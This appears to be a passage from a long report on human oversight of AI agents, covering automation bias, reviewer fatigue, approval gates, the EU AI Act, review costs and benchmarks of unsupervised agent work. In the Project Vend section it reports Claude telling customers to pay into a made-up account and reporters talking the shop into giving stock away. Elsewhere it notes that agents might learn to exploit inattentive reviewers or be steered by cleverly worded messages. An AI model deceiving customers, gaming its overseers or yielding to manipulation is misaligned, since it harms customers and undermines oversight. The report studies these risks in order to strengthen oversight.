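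Because this was a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the result. The centres might have become busier, for example, or begun to see healthier patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the findings might reflect factors other than AI. Budzyń and colleagues also stress the limits of an observational design. A stronger study would also follow similar centres without AI over the same months.

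Even if AI did cause the fall, doctors may simply have got used to waiting for the program to mark something and searched less actively without it. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. Such a habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, and a test some weeks after switching the AI off could distinguish the two. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors who use such programs learn from them.

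### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues build a general argument on evidence of this kind, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents act faster than a person can follow, so she approves steps she hasn't fully understood. The more of the job the agent does, the less she practises it, and the less she knows about the state of the work. Her judgement is then weakest in unfamiliar cases, where the agent is most likely to need correcting. (If developers also train on her approvals, the agent may learn to exploit her inattention.)

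The first part has direct support from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who watched people struggle with long records and miss errors in them. There is also reasonable evidence, including from randomised trials, that people accept wrong advice. The claims about decline over time are less secure. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on users' reports of boredom and lost attention. They also cite an early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions, but this does not show that those people had become worse reviewers.

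The colonoscopy study measured how well doctors worked without the AI, but not how well they caught its mistakes, and it concerned people who used AI to do their own work. Mitchell and colleagues reply, in effect, that people who use agents also oversee them, since the same person gives the task and approves the steps. That is true of a programmer with a coding agent, but less so of a fraud specialist who sees only the cases an assistant refers to her and does the rest of her work unaided. To test the central claim, researchers would have to follow reviewers for months and measure how many known errors they catch at the start and end.

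Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections.

One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned when to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs a person to authorise its actions, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't learn the harder one. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, although they still lost a great deal of accuracy.

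Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals are tools, but they doubt that better tools alone will be enough, because explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader's judgment, and only help if the reader is alert. The new Magentic-UI interface supports their doubt, since it made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more errors. But the right tool can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

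The traffic light gave doctors outside information, whereas the Magentic-UI interface mostly rearranged what the agent had said about itself. This may be why only the traffic light helped. However, researchers had inserted the errors in the trial, and other models may spot inserted errors more easily than the mistakes that models make naturally, some of which those other models may also make.

The last objection is that better-aligned systems will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has yet demonstrated a system good enough to do without it, that flexible agents will always fail sometimes, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if people prefer agreeable answers. The objection has more merit than they allow when faults are rare. An assistant that makes 1 fault in 1,000 decisions and has no reviewer lets through 1 fault, while one that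 makes 10 and has a reviewer who catches 6 lets through 4. A company can therefore be right to prefer the better assistant even if its staff become worse at checking. This comparison fails if the one remaining fault is a £50,000 payment, or if the company can't know that the fault rate has fallen to 1 in 1,000.

### What might help reviewers

If the clerk writes down her answer before she sees the assistant's, the assistant can't influence her first answer, and any disagreement becomes visible. Chanda's dermatologists did this and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the AI was wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people guessed the answers to hard questions in law, medicine and an invented language before they talked to a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. People who also read arguments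 for both possible answers did better on questions the model had got wrong, though not significantly better overall. The study used older models and people without expertise in the subjects.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found that the order of opinions made no clear difference overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. An assistant that has read the reviewer's answer may repeat it, so a company that wants two independent opinions should keep the reviewer and the assistant from seeing each other's answers before giving their own.

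Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together. Three refunds to one customer under three order numbers may look suspicious only when the reviewer sees them together. Batches also interrupt the reviewer less often. But one click can then approve 40 actions, and a tired reviewer may check the first few and accept the rest. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial that shows which effect is larger.

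A company can plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer catches, using software to stop any she misses from taking effect. This helps estimate how many real errors she misses, which an approval log doesn't show. If a reviewer rejects 4 wrong refunds in every 100 and catches 40 out of 100 planted errors, her manager can estimate that she also catches 40% of real errors, and so that about 10 refunds in every 100 are wrong (4/0.4 = 10).

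The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones. If they are too obvious and she catches 80% of them, he will conclude that there were 5 wrong refunds, half the real number. He also needs plenty of planted errors, because catching 60 out of 100 puts her catch rate between about 50% and 70%, a far more precise estimate than 6 out of 10 would give. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

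*Rotation and breaks.* Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is a good argument for short shifts, and Mitchell and colleagues note that a scheduled break works even when a reviewer hasn't noticed she is tired. But that limit comes from people watching for rare signals, and someone reading refund requests may stay attentive for more or less time. A company could find out by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

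*Practice without AI.* Regular unaided work should preserve the skill that review depends on, but occasional unaided work may not be enough. Doctors in the colonoscopy study still did some examinations without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the decline, the unaided work did not prevent it. Practice with feedback on what the doctor missed might do better, since an ordinary examination doesn't reveal the adenomas nobody found.

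A manager with a target for closed cases has a reason to approve them. Mitchell and colleagues would give the review to someone who doesn't gain by approving, and would drop targets that reward volume. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, adds that reviewers need the authority to object without a penalty. The advice is sensible, but neither source measures its effect. Money alone may not help much. Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants about a possible £6 bonus, and it made no significant difference to their accuracy. But the bonus was small and depended on whether an AI could profit from copying their questions, so the result is weak evidence about a reviewer whose salary depends on approving.

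### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Developers must also provide the system in a way that lets the overseer stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

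These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in *The National Law Review* (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

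Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, had already objected to rules of this type in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they expect people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. He thought such policies were harmful, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case to public review.

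Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires developers to build systems that a person can oversee, and that a separate article requires the organisations using them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the law doesn't simply rely on people being attentive. Mitchell and colleagues would add that testing before release can't reveal everything an agent might do, so someone has to be able to step in. Even a person who misses most individual errors can use the power to stop a system once complaints start to arrive.

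This reply is more convincing about overseers' ability to stop a system than about their ability to notice its errors. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and knew that AI makes mistakes, but flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. Awareness of automation bias is therefore weak evidence that oversight will be effective. A test could satisfy both Green's demand for proof and Article 14's requirement of effectiveness by measuring how many known faults trained overseers catch under normal working conditions, though Article 14 sets no minimum for that number.

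## How is supervision built into a workflow, and what does it cost?

A customer writes to a shop that her £180 coffee machine has started leaking after five weeks, and asks for her money back. The shop's AI assistant finds her order, looks at her photo, checks the returns policy, decides what she is owed, writes a reply and sends the payment. A clerk could check its work at any of these steps, but few shops can afford to check every step of every refund. The workflow's designer has to decide which steps to check and what should trigger a check, and then find enough people to do the checking.

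### Where a check can go

The advisory firm Gartner distinguishes four places for a check, in an article that ITmedia (2026) carried in Japanese:

- Before an action. The assistant proposes to pay £180, and the payment waits until a clerk approves it. Each approval takes staff time and delays the customer, so Gartner would reserve this check for actions where a mistake costs more than the delay.
- In mid-task. The photo shows water under the machine, and the assistant can't tell a broken seal from limescale. It asks a clerk and carries on with her answer, which is usually cheaper than redoing the case later.
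- Before release. The assistant finishes its reply to the customer, but the reply goes out only after a clerk has read it. Meanwhile the assistant can work on other cases. This works for an email, which can wait an hour, but not for a live chat.
- Afterwards. A supervisor rereads a sample of closed cases. This comes too late for the cases in the sample, but it can show that the assistant's work is getting worse.

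Checking a sample of work reveals common faults sooner than rare ones. If a shop closes 480 refunds a day and a supervisor rereads 2% of them, she sees about 10 a day. If 1% of refunds are wrong, she will see an error about every ten days. If a software update raises the error rate to 10%, she will see about one a day and should notice the change within a week. But a fault that affects one refund in 10,000 would appear in her sample only about once every three years. If such a fault could cost a lot of money, the shop needs to check refunds before paying them.

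### What sets off a check

The same article lists five triggers. The examples and weaknesses in this table are illustrations for the shop.

| Trigger | Coffee-machine example | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The assistant can't tell a fault from limescale | Mistakes the assistant is confident about |
| Subject matter | The customer mentions that the leak scalded her | A complaint in words the software doesn't recognise |
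| Breach of permissions | The assistant tries to pay a card that didn't buy the machine | A wrong payment to the right card |
| Size of impact | The payment is above £50 | Several small payments that add up |
| Random selection | The case falls into the 2% sample | Most cases, by design |

Only the uncertainty trigger depends on the assistant's estimate of its own chance of error, and the handover threshold applies to that estimate. A subject-matter rule might, for example, send every injury claim to a person, however confident the assistant is. A person should also review any attempt to exceed permissions, even if the software blocks it, because it may mean that someone has tampered with the assistant or that its instructions have a gap. Size limits work better on running totals than on single payments, since four £45 refunds to one customer in a week would each fall under a £50 limit.

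### Enforcing approval in software

The shop can put its £50 rule in the assistant's instructions or in the payment software. An instruction only makes it likely that the assistant will ask for approval. If it complies 99% of the time, about 10 in every 1,000 refunds above £50 go out without approval, and a cleverly worded message from a customer might raise that number. Payment software can reject any refund above £50 that has no approval. This works only if the assistant has no other way to refund customers. For example, if it can issue unlimited store credit, it can bypass the rule by accident.

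Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the cloud company's guide for developers, includes a program that checks whether an expense claim is valid, then pauses until someone approves or rejects it. The agent doesn't have to keep running while it waits, so the pause can last for months. In the guide's examples, the software sends a reminder after 4 hours, passes the request to a manager after 24, and stops waiting after 7 days. The expense program then reports an error and does not process the claim. If it paid the claim instead, the person would only be "on the loop", meaning they could object within the seven days but their approval wouldn't be required.

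Cheng and Cheng propose handling approval in one service that all of a company's agents use, instead of in each agent. The service's rules determine when a request goes to a person, who receives it, what she can do with it, and where it reaches her, such as a dashboard or a messaging app. To lower its limit to £20 during a suspected fraud, the shop can change one rule instead of every assistant that can issue refunds. The service also keeps all the decisions in one place, where managers can compare them. But a mistake in a shared rule affects every agent at once.

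A software gate guarantees that someone clicked "approve", but not that they were paying attention. For agents that act alone, Gartner (2026) also recommends quick ways to undo their actions, as well as circuit breakers that halt an agent when it crosses a limit. A shop might stop all automatic refunds if they exceed £5,000 in an hour, to limit the damage from a mistake that reviewers missed.

### What the reviewer sees and can change

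In Cheng and Cheng's design, a request for approval includes the state of the task, the proposed action, the assistant's confidence and any constraints. For the coffee machine, the request might include the proposed £180 payment, the £50 limit that made the assistant stop, and its uncertainty about the limescale. The clerk also needs the customer's message, the photo and the order record, not only the assistant's summary. The software should tie her approval to that exact amount and card, so that the assistant can't change either afterwards.

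"Approve" and "reject" are poor options for work that is mostly right. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser interface that lets people edit an agent's plans and drafts before the agent acts on them. The interface works with agents that otherwise run in a terminal, a text-only window where plans, actions and messages scroll past in one stream.

In one demonstration, a user asked Claude Code to plan the training of an image-recognition model. In the terminal, the agent asked which programming framework to use but did not show the steps that would follow. AgentClick showed the whole plan as a series of cards. The user added instructions to two cards, one to save the model every 10 rounds of training and the other to keep the graphics processor at least 90% busy. The agent then carried out the revised plan. Similarly, a clerk could change "pay £180" to "offer a repair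 first" in a refund plan and leave the other steps alone.

In another demonstration, the user asked for a lighter style with emoji in one paragraph of an email. AgentClick can save edits in a file of notes when the user gives a reason for them, and the agent used the new style in its next reply without being asked again. Users don't have to repeat a correction, but the agent might also use emoji in an email to someone who has just complained about a scald. People can inspect and edit the notes, so they can limit where a preference applies.

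Zhuang and colleagues offer three demonstrations of AgentClick but no user study, so there is no evidence yet that it helps people catch more errors or finish sooner. Editing a plan probably takes longer than clicking "approve". AgentClick connects to an agent through written instructions that tell the agent when to submit its work for review. This makes AgentClick easy to add to existing agents, but an agent might not follow the instructions. A company would still need its payment or email software to enforce approval for actions that must never go ahead without it.

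### Turning a fix into an instruction

An edit can improve one plan, but other staff and assistants may face the same problem later. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes how a team at Amazon Web Services used an agent to turn engineers' fixes into shared instructions. The team ran an online data-reporting service, with eight engineers taking weekly turns on call. They used a runbook, a collection of documents explaining how to diagnose and fix known problems.

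The full system worked as follows:

1. An alarm or a customer opened a ticket. The agent searched the runbook, consulted logs and earlier responses where useful, and posted its assessment. Half of its first comments appeared within 36 seconds.
2. The engineer on call decided what to do, fixed the problem and described her steps in the ticket.
3. When she closed the ticket, an agent compared the first assessment with what she had done, and searched the runbook for her steps. It treated the steps it couldn't find as missing knowledge.
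4. The agent posted the gap on the ticket and suggested an addition to the runbook.
5. An engineer could turn the suggestion into a proposed change, which a colleague reviewed before it went into the runbook.

The agent's instructions included an example in which an engineer found corrupted data with a database query and repaired it with a command. If the runbook mentioned neither, the agent was to suggest adding both. The engineer supplied the missing knowledge by doing her job, as long as she wrote down what she did.

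In one incident, a faulty internal software library caused a failure that no document covered. The agent found only a loosely related page, so the engineer relied on her own judgement and later wrote a new page. In another case, the agent suggested checking a log file that didn't exist, and a reviewer rejected it. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting the agent read its own earlier suggestions, because it can treat a wrong one as evidence and repeat it.

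The study covered 232 tickets over 17 weeks. In the first phase, the agent only assessed new tickets, while in the second it also looked for gaps and suggested changes. D'Antonio and Xie report that tickets took less time to resolve as the study went on, but the phase averages calculated here from their weekly figures don't show an improvement.

| | First phase (8 weeks) | Second phase (9 weeks) |
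|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer's request | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Changes to the runbook | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |

Resolution times did fall during the first phase, after a slow third week, but they were longer on average in the second. Engineers also made fewer changes per ticket once the agent began suggesting them. This doesn't show that the suggestions did harm. The number of tickets doubled, and the first phase may have filled the most obvious gaps. (The paper's text mentions 28 changes in the whole study, but its weekly figures add up to 49.)

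Engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it, but the study had no control group and no figures from before they started using the agent. It did not measure how long engineers took to diagnose a problem, the step the agent was most likely to speed up, or whether the new passages improved later assessments. It does show that documentation competes with other work for time. In two busy weeks of the second phase, the team received 48 tickets and made only two changes to the runbook, so a company that wants corrections to accumulate has to set aside time for them.

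### What large companies did

Larger companies have mostly kept people in the loop. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, draw on three years of MIT research into how companies adopted generative AI. They interviewed people at more than 20 mostly large, established firms in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. MIT's summary gives a figure of more than 50 companies, but this includes organisations that only attended meetings. Many interviewees were managers, so the study is better evidence of what companies intended than of how reviewers spent their day.

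Across these companies, staff did less of the work themselves and supervised more of it. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, a model drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. The investment firm MFS explored having AI draft client proposals for an internal team to correct. Agents appeared only near the end of the study, and the companies used them much like older software "bots", with a person taking over when one got stuck.

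One technology company, which the study calls Zeta, used a language model to summarise and categorise customers' questions but not to write the replies, because the company couldn't predict what the model would write. Instead, a conventional program sent a fixed reply for each category. The refund assistant could handle common requests this way. Staff could approve each reply once, and afterwards would only need to check that the model was choosing the right category. But a fixed reply wouldn't suit the customer with the scald, so the system would still need to send her case to a person.

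Armstrong and Shah found that companies at first judged their AI tools by how many employees used them, and later by how much time the tools saved. Time saved is an incomplete measure if it leaves out the time someone else spends checking. Armstrong and Shah also warn that supervising AI can be a tedious job of reading its output or a skilled one of solving its problems, depending on how the company designs the work.

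### How many reviewers a workflow needs

The number of reviewers a company needs is

items per hour × share referred × hours per review.

Suppose a shop's agents process 60 refunds an hour and refer 20% of them to a human reviewer, who spends six minutes on each. That makes 12 referrals an hour, which take 1.2 hours to review. One reviewer can handle 10 an hour, so she falls two behind every hour. After an eight-hour day, 16 customers are waiting, and after a five-day week, 80 are, which is a full day's work for her. If the agents double their output, the shop needs 2.4 reviewers, so it would have to employ three full-time, or two full-time and one for a few hours a day.

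A company also needs more review capacity than the average number of referrals requires, because referrals arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and reviews of varying length, if one reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour and receives 8, each case waits an average of 24 minutes before she starts on it. If she receives 9, the average wait is 54 minutes. Both waits are half as long if every review takes exactly six minutes. A company that keeps its reviewers busy all day should therefore expect long delays.

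If the shop won't hire anyone, it can refer fewer cases or have its reviewer work faster. One reviewer could keep up if the agents referred one refund in six, and the shop could choose to stop sending her the least risky cases. She could also keep up by cutting each review from six minutes to five. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, because she only has to skip the order record now and then, and a log of approvals won't show that she did.

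### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a software company when AI sped up the work. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

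| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer slightly more than doubled, but He and colleagues don't attribute the whole increase to AI, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and other things changed at the company in the same months. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods give increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. They argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also found that pull requests had become larger, which suggests that developers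 weren't simply splitting their work to meet the target.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People reviewed more code than before, but if the review figures start from the same period as the totals, about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%). The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without a comment.

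The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviews may have caught what human reviews used to catch, or the missing human reviews may have caught few serious faults. But reversals are a coarse measure, because they miss undiscovered faults, service failures, and code that will be hard to change later. Reversals per developer also rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, though output rose faster.

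Two studies of public code projects found different review rates for work done with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The typical rate for AI-written ones was about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused much of it.

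When people do review AI-written code, they may discuss it more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than code written by people. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than those from people. Pull requests from all five were still accepted faster on average, possibly because the agents received smaller, better-defined tasks. At He's company, by contrast, AI-written changes spent longer in review than the same developers' other changes of similar size.

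### Review as a share of running costs

Checking an assistant's work can cost more than running the assistant. If the shop's reviewer costs £30 an hour, a six-minute review costs £3. She reviews one refund in five, so review costs an average of 60p per refund. If the model costs 20p per refund, review is three quarters of the combined cost.

One bank's figures are similar. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, and the model's processing of text made up 20–25%. This is a single case from a consultancy, and Pan doesn't say how many conversations people checked or what McKinsey counted as oversight. The balance may differ in other work. At the company He and colleagues studied,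 spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

If an agent's running costs are split as they were at the bank, halving the cost of the model would cut them by only 10–12%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut them by 35–37%. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to check less. Whether they can do so safely depends on which checks they drop, and Pan suggests looking for evidence of which checks catch serious problems, which change what the agent does, and which only add delay.

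A log of how often reviewers change a decision is a useful start, but 500 approvals in a row may mean either that the assistant made no mistakes or that the reviewers have stopped reading. Before a shop removes the check, it can plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them, to help tell which is true.

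## How far can assistants work unsupervised?

The evidence on how well assistants work alone is very uneven. In 2026, agents ported a program of more than half a million lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. In a test on ordinary freelance projects, the highest-scoring agent produced acceptable work on fewer than one in six.

### Tasks completed half the time

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has a 50% chance of success. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, not how long the agent runs.

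METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve relating success to task length. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success on a task of length t) = σ(b · log₂(h / t)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that also appears in reward models, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve also gives the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter.

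| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | about 16 hours | about 4 hours |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5. For Mythos Preview, the first figure comes from Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and the second from Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Marcus objects that a 50% bar doesn't address reliable performance at all. If someone gives an agent 20 tasks at its 50% horizon, about 10 will fail, and the person has to find out which ones.

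GPT-5's two figures determine its curve. Extrapolating from them, if the curve holds at higher success rates, GPT-5 would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of just under 4 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% one. If it doubled every four months, a 99% horizon of 30 seconds would reach an hour in a little over two years, so assistants may still become dependable on longer tasks, though later than they reach 50% success on them.

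The 50% figure also averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which tasks are in which group, so a company would have to run its own tasks repeatedly, as in pass^k, to find out.

For the strongest models, even the 50% figure is uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a wide interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

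In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

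METR has openly listed ways its original tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the list. A program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and a single mistake seldom has very serious consequences. The people METR timed were also new to the work, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. A colleague who knew the project might need far less time.

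### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients paid for, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, worth more than $140,000 in total. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success if a client would find it at least as good.

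When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest scores: 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Some of the gain may come from the agents' setup, because the newer agents ran in more capable software and a second agent criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for most others.

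If Fable 5 used its whole budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in computing, several times the median price. Someone would also have to pick out the one good result in six. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for this, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on older models. On the newer models, the judge was far too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%.

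For example, one client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in design software, and current agents are weak at operating such software.

Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. Measuring agents by time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder, which works well for coding but not for this mixture of jobs. A manager therefore can't assume that an agent will be reliable on short jobs. An agent that can write a large program in minutes may still fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly.

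Some newer scores on other tests are higher. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. But Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tests of this general kind, including the Remote Labor Index, use well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks. Even a high score wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole job, in which tasks depend on one another and customers change their minds.

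### Running a shop

In Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, gave Claude something closer to a whole job, running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and the shop lost money. For a time, Claude also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

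In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better records of customers and costs, and had to follow a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also appointed an AI manager to supervise the AI shopkeeper, but this helped much less because the manager approved most of the generous offers. The two were also ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in the future, until someone told them that US law forbids it. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving stock away, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

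The models are now out of date, and current ones might resist those reporters. The lessons that the two phases suggest about the job itself are likely to last longer. A fixed procedure improved the routine decisions, but the customers were people with an interest in the outcome who kept inventing requests that no procedure covered. A benchmark in which one simulated customer asks for one refund doesn't include that pressure.

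### Research with and without help

Research is a harder test, because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This is only two cases, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. Still, it is plausible that agents are better at engineering than at choosing experiments, because they find out at once if their code crashes but get no such signal when they run the wrong experiment.

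In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed human intervention along the way.

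A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates how many tasks agents completed on their own. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) relays OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

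Naam uses these figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that time horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. By his estimate, agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. He has already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests.

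Part of this gap comes from how each side measures task length. Naam notes that an expert in a field might work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. He also compares against a projection for current models, not a measurement. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but its direction agrees with the Remote Labor Index and with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

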